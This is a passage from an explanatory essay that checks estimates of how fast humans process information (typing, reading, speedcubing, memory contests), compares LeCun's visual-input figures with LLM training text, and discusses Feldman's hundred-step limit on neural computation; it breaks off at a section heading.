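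−(1/D) Σ log₂ P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where D is the length of the recording in seconds and P is the probability that the model gave to each word w before seeing it. A word with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a word that the model was certain of costs nothing. A model that looked back only two words put the rate at 31 bits per second. A small neural network with a longer view put it at 28, and a much larger one, working from the written text, put it at 25. Better models find speech more predictable, so the true rate is lower still.

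Zheng and Meister's second figure for spoken English, 13 bits per second, is for listening. They multiply a recommended narration speed of 160 words per minute by the typist's 5 bits per word. Kamper's collection of audiobooks contains 9.4 million words in 960 hours, or about 163 words per minute, which is almost the same speed. The two estimates differ because even Kamper's best model needed about 9 bits per word. The model processed each passage without the preceding pages of the book, so 9 is probably too high for a listener following the story, though 5 may still be too low. At 9 bits per word, Zheng and Meister's typist would be working at 18 bits per second.

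*What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an independent estimate by Bergey and DeDeo that the words in speech carry about 13 bits per second. A range of 13 to 25 bits per second seems reasonable for English. All of these figures leave out tone of voice, emotion and the speaker's identity. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, count these as information outside Coupé's 39 bits per second.

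### Reading, cubes and cards

Slow fingers or a slow tongue might explain low output rates, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement.

Their figure for reading is 28 to 45 bits per second. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters, so reading covers between 7/0.25 = 28 and 9/0.2 = 45 letters per second, at 1 bit each. Those rates equal about 340 to 540 words per minute, but Xie and Alanwar cite an average of 238 for non-fiction. The calculation assumes that every pause brings in entirely new letters, although readers often look back. At the average speed, a reader covers 20 letters per second and so takes in about 20 bits per second, or 36 at Kamper's 9 bits per word. Skimming can reach 700 words per minute, but comprehension suffers.

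Competitive puzzle solving gives cleaner numbers, because the puzzle's possible states can be counted. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 2⁶⁵ (Zheng and Meister's text has 10¹⁶, evidently a misprint). Cherry therefore absorbed 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Carrying out the solution took only slightly longer, so his hands were not much slower than his perception.

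Memory contests require people to hold information for longer. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and reconstruct its order after a five-minute delay. The record holder in 2018 studied the cards for 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52!, or about 2²²⁶, possible orders, so memorizing one takes about 226 bits, or 17.7 bits per second of study. In Five-Minute Binary, the record is 1,467 correct digits, or 4.9 bits per second.

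### Checking the odd entries

The highest range in Zheng and Meister's table, 30 to 50 bits per second, is for object recognition. It comes from an experiment by Sziklai (1956), who showed 50 people line drawings of 16 objects at once for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most people recognised two, and one person recognised three. Sziklai treated each answer as a choice from a thousand common nouns. Zheng and Meister write that each named object therefore carries 20 bits, but log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Someone who named two objects conveyed about 20 bits in half a second, which gives their average of 40 bits per second.

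Even 40 bits per second is probably too high. Each picture contained 16 objects, so a viewer who saw the same picture again might have named a different pair. That variation is noise because it carries no information about which picture was on the screen. If viewers picked two objects at random, the noise entropy is the logarithm of the 120 possible pairs, or 6.9 bits. A choice of any two nouns out of a thousand has an entropy of 18.9 bits, so subtracting the noise leaves 12 bits, or 24 bits per second. The calculation may still overstate the rate, because it divides by the time the picture was visible and people can go on processing a picture after it has gone.

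The table's entry for Tetris, a game in which the player fits falling pieces into rows, is too low. Zheng and Meister allow each piece at most 4 orientations and 9 positions, which makes 36 placements, or 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces per second, and 5.2 bits times 3.5 is 18 bits per second. The table lists 7, which is the result of wrongly multiplying the 36 placements by 3.5 before taking the logarithm. Eighteen is an upper limit, since most pieces have fewer than 36 placements and good players choose some placements more often than others.

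For StarCraft, a strategy game in which professionals reach 1,000 actions per minute, the table lists 10 bits per second and the text gives 16.7. Both figures rest on a guess that each action carries about 1 bit.

| Activity | Zheng and Meister (bits per second) | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Choosing among lamps | about 5 | about 5, without the fixed part of the reaction |
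| Tetris | 7 | at most 18 |
| Typing at 120 words per minute | 10 | 10 to 18 |
| StarCraft | 10 | at most 17, if each action carries no more than 1 bit |
| Aimed arm movements | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12; about 5 to 6 with a mouse |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 | 13 to 25 |
| Memorising a card deck | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 20 to 36 |
| Speaking | 39 | 13 to 25 for English |
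| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 | 24 to 40 |

### Ten bits against a billion

Zheng and Meister divide a sensory input of about 1 gigabit per second by a behavioural output of 10 bits per second and get 10⁸, which they call the sifting number. On this account, the brain discards all but one in a hundred million bits it receives. They write that the sifting number may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

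The ratio of a hundred million, however, compares a capacity of one gigabit per second with an achieved rate of 10 bits per second. Using the 1 to 10 megabits per second that the optic nerve carries in normal use lowers the ratio to between a hundred thousand and a million. Replacing 10 bits per second with 40 would reduce it by another factor of four. The gap is still enormous, but it is easier to explain than a factor of a hundred million.

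The comparison also predates the recent attention to it. Xie and Alanwar cite a table that Zimmermann compiled in the 1980s, which gives 10 million bits per second for vision and at most about 40 for conscious processing.

### Standing, walking and stumbling

The estimate of 10 bits per second excludes the information a typist processes to sit upright, breathe and correct the path of each finger while copying a manuscript. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski published this objection in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 as *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition,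 but the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates how much information human behaviour carries. He works at Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, so he has an interest in the brain needing a fast connection. To describe a person's posture, he takes 14 groups of joints, allows each one 10 positions and samples them 10 times per second. This requires 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

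But this repeats the mistake of counting the keys on the keyboard. In a walking person, the position of one knee largely predicts the position of the other, and both predict where they will be a tenth of a second later. Some of the remaining variation is wobble unrelated to the ground or the walker's aims. The 465 bits describe the body without using any of these regularities, so the information rate could be far lower.

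Measuring how much information a person's behaviour carries would require a task with a right answer, such as keeping one's balance. Suppose a platform jolts a standing person twice a second, and each jolt is one of 64 equally likely combinations of direction and strength. If the person's muscles reliably make a different correction for each combination, the corrections carry 6 bits per jolt, or 12 bits per second. If the person also held a conversation, its information rate would add to this. Such an experiment could show that people exceed 10 bits per second without any unusual mental ability.

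In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Neith asked Meister about unconscious processing. Meister agreed that the brain might handle much more information this way, but said that "there's no actual known counterexample". The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence because so few people have looked. Zheng and Meister asked fly researchers and could find no attempt to measure the information rate of a whole animal's behaviour. They made one estimate themselves, 0.62 bits per second, from published recordings of how hard a tethered fly tries to turn when its surroundings rotate. A single motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's visual system carries about a hundred times as much information about the same kind of movement. So automatic control does not always carry a lot of information, although this estimate covers only one dimension of flight.

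Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the missing movements to help explain the low number. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times per second which face to turn. Trained motor programs, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube turn each decision into a precise movement. On this view, people update their goals at ten bits per second, and the body supplies the details of the movement. This is a narrower claim than a speed limit on the whole brain. Sauerbrei accepts it, calling Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

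### Seeing more than one can report

Zheng and Meister argue that an illusion called subjective inflation makes a glance at a busy street seem to reveal far more than a few dozen bits. Vision is sharp only near the centre of the gaze, but people can look at any part of a scene whenever they want, so they feel as if they see all of it clearly at once. Readers can test this by keeping their eyes on one letter of this line and seeing how few letters they can recognise on either side. Zheng and Meister also suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table.

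The first test supports them better than the second. Guests who cannot describe the table may have seen the details and forgotten them, or never had a reason to put them into words. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) cites an experiment by Landman and colleagues (2003), in which observers briefly retained far more of a scene than they could voluntarily describe. Some of the detail in visual experience therefore seems to be real. This would not change the rate of behaviour, which counts only information that affects what a person does, but it makes that rate a poor measure of how much people see.

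Photographic memory would be a more direct counterexample, because it would let people report what they had seen at a glance. A 1970 paper describes a woman who could look at a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye and, on another day, merge it in her mind with a second pattern shown to the other eye. She studied each pattern for two minutes, which implies about 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no one has published a confirmation since. They add that people with such a memory should easily win contests like Five-Minute Binary, where the record is below 5 bits per second.

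### One limit or several

After the corrections, the rates in the table still range from about 5 to 40 bits per second. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of 5 to 20, which excludes the published values for reading, speech and object recognition. Zheng and Meister argue that an eightfold spread hardly matters compared with a ratio of a hundred million, and that many of their estimates are reliable only to within a factor of two.

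This is a fair defence of the ratio, but it doesn't show that a single limit applies to all these tasks. If one did, memory champions would presumably absorb information from cards and binary digits at similar rates, but they absorb it more than three times as fast from cards. The tasks also differ in who performed them and for how long. One record holder took 13 seconds to memorise the cards, a different one took five minutes to memorise the digits, and Hick's volunteers were not champions.

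Experiments that vary the difficulty of a single task are more informative. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, note that the case for a constant rate came from simple choice tasks like Hick's. They studied people tracking a visual signal with their hands, and split the information shared by the signal and the movement into two parts. The first was predictable from what came before, and they regard it as requiring almost no effort. The second was used to correct errors after something unexpected happened, and it increased as the task became harder. People therefore seem to adjust their rate to the demands of the task, as they would if they were trying to limit mental effort. There could still be a ceiling, but the rate someone reaches in one task does not show where it is.

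The evidence supports a rough estimate of a few bits to a few tens of bits per second for deliberate activities. Ten bits per second is a convenient label for that range.

### Output and thinking

Zheng and Meister extend their conclusion from behaviour to thought. They begin with the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other identifies it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) things. If the guesser usually wins, the first player has selected one of about a million possibilities in a few seconds, at a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

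The information rate of behaviour measures only the result of a person's thinking, and reaching that result can take much more processing. Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves and considers them for five minutes. The chosen move carries at most 5 bits, so the rate is at most one sixtieth of a bit per second. Yet the player may have examined dozens of positions and rejected nearly all of them. A stronger player might make the same move after ten seconds, at thirty times the rate, because they had less to work out. Like Shannon's machine for calculating π, a person can do a lot of work and produce very little information.

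Tasks that separate perception from movement rule out slow movement as the explanation for the low rates. Meister told The Transmitter that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, and the 5.5 seconds Cherry spent studying the cube support him. But a cube solver still has to remember the result and act on it later, so the measurement includes only what the solver remembered until the solution and leaves out anything else they noticed, worked out or discarded along the way.

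Zheng and Meister think the feeling of a much faster inner life is an illusion. A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes it seem as if they could do all of them at once, but they do one at a time. That explains how the feeling could arise even if thought is slow, but it is not evidence that thought is slow. Jiang regards the rate of any inner stream of plans and meanings as an open empirical question.

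### Implants as a test

Elon Musk has given the slowness of communicating through the fingers, which he calls "just too slow", as a reason for founding Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. An implant should let people communicate faster if their hands and mouths are what limit them. But Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, which he could do just as well by telephone.

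Researchers have tested brain-computer interfaces mainly on people with paralysis. The table below gives the results in bits, assuming 1 bit per character, as for the typist, and 5 characters per word. The rates for the two pointing devices come instead from Fitts's measure of difficulty.

| Method | Measured speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing with the Brainfingers headband | – | 0.3 to 0.5 |
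| Pointing with a mouse | – | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 words per minute | 5.2 |
| Implant that decodes speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 words per minute | 6.5 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 words per minute | 13 |

The two speech implants appeared in the same issue of *Nature* in 2023. A 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, lists 78 words per minute as the record for communication through an implant. That is about twice the 36 words per minute people type on a smartphone and about half the speed of conversation. The conversions ignore decoding errors, so the true rates are lower.

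A more recent implant decodes finger movements. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a man with paralysis moved virtual fingers to 143 targets per minute. For him to reach 10 bits per second, each target would have to carry 4.2 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 18 equally likely positions.

Published bit rates for interfaces are often higher than the conversions in the table because engineers count bits differently. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* analyses a device that flashes a grid of 36 symbols and detects the brain's response to the one the user wants. The paper counts each selection as log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits, which treats all the symbols as equally likely. At a theoretical minimum of 1.5 to 3 seconds per selection, this gives 1.7 to 3.4 bits per second. But a character of English text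 carries only about 1 bit, so a user writing English at that speed conveys 0.3 to 0.7 bits per second. The bit rate announced for an implant can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how quickly its user can express anything. Predictive text can also mislead, because a program that completes a sentence adds words without adding information from the user.

These results are consistent with Zheng and Meister's prediction, but they do not yet test it well. The fastest implants decode attempts to speak, so they can hardly run faster than speech. Their speeds also depend on how many neurons the electrodes reach and how well the software interprets the signals, so an implant twice as fast would mostly show that the engineering had improved.

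The prediction is also a poor guide to how much data an implant has to record. Angle compares the problem to photographing a number plate. The plate takes only a few dozen bits to transmit, but an eight-pixel camera could not read it. An implant may likewise have to record thousands of times more data than its user expresses.

A real test of Zheng and Meister's claim would be an implant that let someone compose and confirm messages faster than people can speak, with information measured the same way for the messages and for speech. Confirmation is needed because, as Jiang notes, an implant with many electrodes may pick up words that a person is reading, considering or suppressing, as well as the ones they want to say. Decoding all of these would produce a high bit rate and show that the brain contains more information than a person expresses, which nobody disputes. It would count against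 the claim only if the person could also choose the words at that rate.

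## How much a person learns through the senses

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who formerly led AI research at Meta, calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 terabytes through the eyes. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who lived to a hundred and never slept would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Their figure is 25,000 times smaller, although it covers a life 25 times as long.

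### The two calculations

LeCun multiplies the data rate of the optic nerve, which he puts at about a megabyte per second, by the 16,000 hours that a child has spent awake by the age of four. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes these numbers, which give

10⁶ bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun rounds this up to 10¹⁴ bytes. His rate of one megabyte (8 megabits) per second per optic nerve is close to the 8.75 megabits per second that Koch and colleagues estimated for humans. Neighbouring ganglion cells send overlapping signals, which could lower the total to about 6 × 10¹² bytes.

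He estimates that the training text of a large language model is also 10¹⁴ bytes. He says a person would need 400,000 years to read it, which is about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Since a child receives as much data in four years, he concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". The two totals match only loosely. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives 10¹⁴ bytes as the size of all the text on the internet, and Finxter's *A 4-Year-Old Child Has Seen 50x More Information Than the Biggest LLMs!* quotes an earlier version in which the child had received 50 times as much data as the model.

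Zheng and Meister estimate how much a person could learn in a century by multiplying 10 bits per second by 3.2 billion seconds, which gives 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.9 gigabytes. They describe this as learning non-stop at the limit of a Speed Cards champion, but the champion's rate was 17.7 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. They add at most 0.8 gigabytes for the genome's contribution, counting 2 bits for each of its three billion bases as if every base independently shaped the brain.

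At 10 bits per second, the child's 16,000 waking hours would yield only 72 megabytes. LeCun's total for the same hours is 800,000 times larger because he uses a rate of 8 megabits per second. The dispute is about which rate measures learning. LeCun counts everything the eye sends to the brain, while Zheng and Meister count only what a person could later act on or report.

Both definitions have obvious counterexamples. The brain loses much of what reaches it almost at once. For example, the detail that people see but cannot report is held in a store that decays rapidly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. On the other hand, people can recognise a face they could not describe, and ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance.

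### Measuring what people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used what people retained in experiments to estimate how much information long-term memory holds. The basic method was to compare people who had seen the material with people who had not, so that lucky or intelligent guesses would not count as memories.

Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, describes the test for reading. People correctly guessed a passage's missing words 48 per cent of the time if they had never seen it, and 63 per cent of the time if they had read it once. Landauer took the gain from reading to be log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits per word, which is 1.2 bits per second at his volunteers' reading speed. For pictures he found 2.3 bits per second. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, reports that music, sentences and nonsense syllables also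 gave results near 2 bits per second, after delays of minutes to days.

A lifetime total also has to allow for forgetting. If a person gains r bits per second and loses a fixed fraction λ of the store each second, the amount left after T seconds is

M = (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λT))

Landauer roughly estimated λ, the fraction of remembered information a person forgets each waking second, at one in a billion. Seventy years of 16-hour days contain 1.47 billion waking seconds. A person gaining 2 bits per second would collect 2.9 billion bits in that time, but forgetting reduces this to about 1.5 billion bits, or 190 megabytes. Lesk's *How Much Information Is There In the World?* lists Landauer's five estimates, which range from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits and average 227 megabytes.

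Smith objects to the use of average success rates. Suppose half the words in a passage are obvious and the other half each have 64 equally likely candidates. Readers will guess about half the words correctly, so Landauer's method gives 1 bit per word, but the true average is half of log₂ 64, or 3 bits. Smith's correction, which is self-published and also rough, raises the lifetime total to about 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes.

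Another experiment offers a check on the rate for pictures. Standing describes a 1970 study in which he, Conezio and Haber showed people 2,560 photographs for 5 or 10 seconds each. When later shown pairs of photographs, the viewers picked the familiar one about 90 per cent of the time. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains how a model by Landauer converts such scores into bits. The model gives each picture a random code and assumes that people make mistakes when two pictures share a code.

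Suppose a viewer who finds both photographs familiar has to guess, and is wrong half the time. An error rate of 10 per cent then means that one new photograph in five shares a code with an old one. With 2,560 old photographs, that requires about 11,500 possible codes, or 13.5 bits per picture. Dividing by the viewing time gives 1.3 to 2.7 bits per second, in line with Landauer's figure. This is a minimum, because a viewer may remember details that the test did not require.

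These rates are lower than 10 bits per second because they describe ordinary people and longer delays. A few hundred megabytes is a better estimate than 4 gigabytes for the facts and images that a person learns over a lifetime and can recognise later. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how many bits people gain when they learn to ride a bicycle, so the estimate leaves out physical skills.

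### What the synapses could hold

Most neuroscientists believe that the brain stores memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses. Zheng and Meister assume 10¹⁴ synapses, each with enough distinguishable strengths to hold 5 bits. That gives a storage capacity of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 62.5 terabytes, which they round to 50.

This is an upper limit because it counts every combination of synapse strengths as a possible brain, with each synapse free to store something different from its neighbours. Similarly, a printed page made up of a million black or white dots could hold a million bits, but 2,000 characters of English carry only about 2,000 bits. Most arrangements of the dots wouldn't form text, just as most arrangements of synapses presumably wouldn't make a working brain.

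The upper limit is also uncertain. Merkle cites synapse counts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, which at 5 bits each would give 6 to 600 terabytes. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a capacity of about 1,000 terabytes, which would require 1.6 × 10¹⁵ synapses at 5 bits each.

If the brain's synapses can hold 62.5 terabytes, a child who stored everything the optic nerve delivered would fill them soon after turning four. A person therefore cannot retain LeCun's total unless the brain compresses it heavily. The amount people have been shown to remember would fill only a tiny part of that capacity. Landauer speculated that the surplus allows flexible and creative recall. Zheng and Meister suggest that it leaves room for wasteful methods of storage, which may be the only kind that biological learning can use.

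### Kittens among stripes

The obvious reply to Zheng and Meister is that the brain learns a great deal from the senses without the person noticing. They answer with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees instead of the normal 180. Their visual cortex partly reorganised itself to match. Even if it had adapted perfectly, Zheng and Meister argue, the kittens would have gained only

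log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

One could quibble with this measure, since it is the number of bits needed to pick one of 4.5 equal ranges. Specifying the centre of the range to the nearest 5 degrees would take log₂ 36, or about 5 bits, which is still tiny.

The brain needs to learn very little information about edges because they have much the same statistics in every part of a scene. It can learn these statistics once and apply them everywhere, as the retina does by repeating about a hundred types of cell across the visual field. Zheng and Meister extend the argument to colours and to the frequencies of patterns in space and time. They think a few bits can describe each of these.

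The argument carries over to some physical knowledge. Objects fall in the same way on the left of the room as on the right, and a child can learn how fast they fall to one part in 32 with 5 bits. The argument works less well for what objects look like. A child who knows the shape of a cup can recognise one anywhere in view without learning more for each position, but that knowledge helps little with the shape of a ladder or a dog, so the total number of bits grows with the number of kinds of object. By the calculation above, people who looked at 2,560 photographs for a few hours retained about 35,000 bits. Cloth, water, sand and faces also each move in their own way, and we can't work out how many bits it takes to learn those movements from the kittens' two bits.

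Such items add up quickly when a person learns a language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* uses deliberately rough calculations to estimate the total at about 12 million bits for a single language. This is millions of times what the kittens gained, but a person taking in 10 bits per second could acquire it in 333 hours. The kitten example therefore greatly understates how much there is to learn, but the limit of a few gigabytes may still be high enough.

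Recall cannot be the test of learning, because the stripes changed the kittens' brains even though the kittens didn't have to remember any particular stripe. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could in principle exceed 10 bits per second, but say that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how.

### How much evidence an answer takes

A learner may need far more data than it stores. Suppose a coin lands heads either 51 or 49 per cent of the time. The correct answer is only one bit of information, but a person would need nearly 7,000 tosses to get it right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, the kittens saw an enormous number of striped images to learn their two bits.

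LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes make more sense as an estimate of the evidence available to a child than of what the child learns. His comparison with a language model's training text is then at least between two amounts of input. But it assumes that a byte from the eye is about as useful for learning as a byte of text.

Most critics doubt this because video is repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 60 megabytes by LeCun's measure and learns almost nothing after the first second. Text is also redundant, but less than video. At 1 bit per character, the model's 10¹⁴ bytes of text still contain about an eighth of their nominal information.

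LeCun partly concedes the point in his own research. According to The Next Web, he favours a design called JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of a scene instead of every pixel and discards unpredictable detail. He told James Manyika in an interview that self-supervised learning, in which a system trains by predicting parts of its own data, is much harder from video than from text (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

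Repetition may have some value, however. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) uses head-camera recordings that parents collected from 100 infants to examine how eight kinds of object appeared at mealtimes. It proposes that seeing the same individual objects repeatedly helps infants generalise to new ones. Even if repeated frames add few bits in Shannon's sense, they may show which changes in an image leave the object the same.

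People blind from birth are harder to reconcile with LeCun's argument. They receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around, and blindness by itself does not prevent normal intelligence. Language does not make up for the missing data either. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most 105 million words by age four, assuming a deliberately high 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. Written out, that is about 630 megabytes, or 160,000 times less than the model's text.

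LeCun could reply that blind children explore the world by touch and sound. Smith estimates that all the senses together take in at most about twice as much information as vision alone, so the other senses combined could carry as much as the eyes, though this is an upper limit, not a measurement. With this reply, LeCun could still claim that children need contact with the physical world, but not that they need 10¹⁴ bytes of vision.

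### Training models on what children see

Researchers have begun training models on children's raw visual experience to test how much can be learned from it. Many use SAYCam, about 400 hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. The early studies depended on hand-typed transcripts, mostly of one child's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data and built separate datasets for all three children.

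*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) uses 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Its models learn by matching the video images with the words spoken at the same time. If the word "ball" occurs in many different scenes, a model can work out which object they have in common. The models learned to connect objects with their names, but they performed far better when they started with visual representations learned from internet images than when they learned from the children's video alone.

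Tests of such models also have weaknesses. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), benchmarks based on child development, including BabyLM for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, typically have small samples and cover little of the language. They may also test words that are missing from the small collection of recordings a model was trained on.

The poor results from children's video suggest that raw visual data is less informative per byte than LeCun's comparison implies, at least with current training methods. The evidence is limited, because 2,441 hours is only 15 per cent of one four-year-old's waking life, and the recordings come from dozens of homes. The models were also trained only on recordings, whereas a child can pick up a ball, turn it over and drop it. If a child's experience is informative because of those actions, more recorded video may not be enough for models to match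 children.

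## How many steps fit into a fast thought

An answer that carries few bits can still take a lot of work, but when the brain answers very quickly, it has time for only a limited number of operations one after another. Researchers call this the hundred-step limit, or the 100-step rule.

### Half a second divided by five milliseconds

Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, derived the limit from two observations. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons have a basic computing speed of a few milliseconds. If each neuron in a chain takes 5 milliseconds to respond to the one before it, the longest chain that fits is

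500 milliseconds / 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps

The paper's total implies a figure of 5 milliseconds, though the paper does not state it. The figure agrees with later measurements of how long neurons take to pass on a signal.

The result is a maximum because part of the half-second is spent turning light or sound into nerve signals and moving the mouth or hand. If those took 200 milliseconds, only 300 would remain for everything in between. The limit also depends on how long a step takes.

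| Time per step | Steps in 300 milliseconds | Steps in 500 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 300 | 500 |
| 5 milliseconds | 60 | 100 |
| 10 milliseconds | 30 | 50 |
| 20 milliseconds | 15 | 25 |

Estimates of the number of steps vary. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, allowed a hundred steps for tasks that last about a second, or 10 milliseconds per step. Mallon, in lecture notes on the argument, allows 100 to 1,000 steps per second. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, wrote that a neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire, which would leave at most 50 steps in half a second. "About a hundred" is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it was precise enough for the argument that researchers built on it, which concerned programs with millions of steps.

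### The case against serial programs

Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, made this argument repeatedly in the 1980s. Later authors usually cite his 1982 paper with Dana Ballard. McClelland (1988) credits Feldman's early papers with introducing the term "connectionist models" for networks of many simple units that store information in the strengths of their connections.

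In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious constraint that biology places on theories of thinking. He seriously doubted theories that relied on central control and symbol manipulation, because there was no obvious way to build them out of neurons. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) concluded that the 100-step rule eliminates any conventional computer model of simple tasks. Almost all the hardware in a conventional computer is passive memory, which sits idle until a processor fetches something from it. A brain that worked this way would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

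According to Feldman and colleagues, the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for tasks like naming pictures and were still much less general than people. At 5 milliseconds per step, a program with a million steps would take 83 minutes to name a picture.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who edited a two-volume collection on connectionism in 1986, used the limit as a rule for building theories. Rumelhart said that an explanation of perception, memory retrieval or sentence comprehension should not require more than about a hundred elementary operations in sequence. To stay within that limit, a brain with billions of slow components has to use many of them at once.

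Comparing a hundred steps with a million is not quite fair, because the two kinds of step differ so much in size. One instruction in a serial computer changes a number or two, whereas one neural step takes place all over the brain at once. By Lennie's figures, the synapses of the cortex receive about 250 billion spikes every 5 milliseconds. The brain can do a huge number of operations in that time, but it can't do many in sequence. The argument therefore shows that the brain does not run such programs one instruction at a time, but the programs might need fewer than a million steps if someone rewrote them to do most of their work in parallel.

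### What counts as a step

Mallon points out that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Printing a document is one step for the user, who clicks a button, but many for the computer, which has to print the first letter, the second letter and so on. The hundred-step limit therefore needs a definition that fixes the size of a step.

A step is most usefully defined as a change in one neuron's output that causes a change in the next neuron's output. The number of steps in a thought is the length of the longest chain of such changes. A spike alone doesn't count as a step, because it has no effect until it reaches another cell. The delay at the synapse doesn't count either, because the receiving cell may start to respond and then fail to fire. An estimate of 500 steps in half a second, at 1 millisecond each, is therefore too high for ordinary neurons.

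It is harder to say how much information a neuron can pass on in one step. Feldman estimated that a neuron firing 100 times per second conveys about five bits, enough to specify one letter of the alphabet. If a receiving cell had to distinguish the 32 levels in five bits by counting from 0 to 31 spikes, it would need 310 milliseconds at that rate, and only one such message would fit into half a second.

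Groups of neurons avoid this wait. A hundred cells that each fire 100 times per second produce about 50 spikes in 5 milliseconds. A cell that receives input from all of them can respond to their combined rate almost at once. The hundred-step limit is realistic only if neurons work in groups like this, or if a step passes on something simpler than a firing rate, such as whether a spike has arrived.

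Some mental operations also take many neural steps. Feldman and colleagues built a network of 26 units and 138 links to model the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two orientations. Units that represent compatible features, such as two corners that would both be near the viewer, excite one another, and units that represent incompatible features inhibit one another. Activity passes back and forth until the network settles on one interpretation. If this took ten rounds of 5 milliseconds each, a decision would take 50 milliseconds, and only ten would fit into half a second. A psychologist might reasonably call each decision a step, but the hundred-step limit applies to the rounds.

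Photoreceptors signal without spikes, so the next cell can begin to respond before their voltage has finished changing. Successive steps therefore overlap, but they aren't necessarily faster. A simple filter with a cone's bandwidth of 20 hertz takes about 8 milliseconds to complete most of its response to a sudden change.

Electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one cell into another, save time because they don't have to release a chemical. But the receiving cell must still charge up before it can fire. If every synapse in a chain were electrical and each saved 1 of the 5 milliseconds a step takes, the limit would rise from 100 steps to 125.

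Precise spike timing could increase the information in each step, since a spike 2 milliseconds early would mean something different from one 2 milliseconds late. It would not increase the number of steps. Feldman and colleagues thought the nervous system was too noisy for such delicate codes. Beniaguev (2023) takes nearly the opposite view in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, and his experiments suggest that a single neuron can do much more in one step than connectionists assumed.

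### Copying one neuron with a deep network

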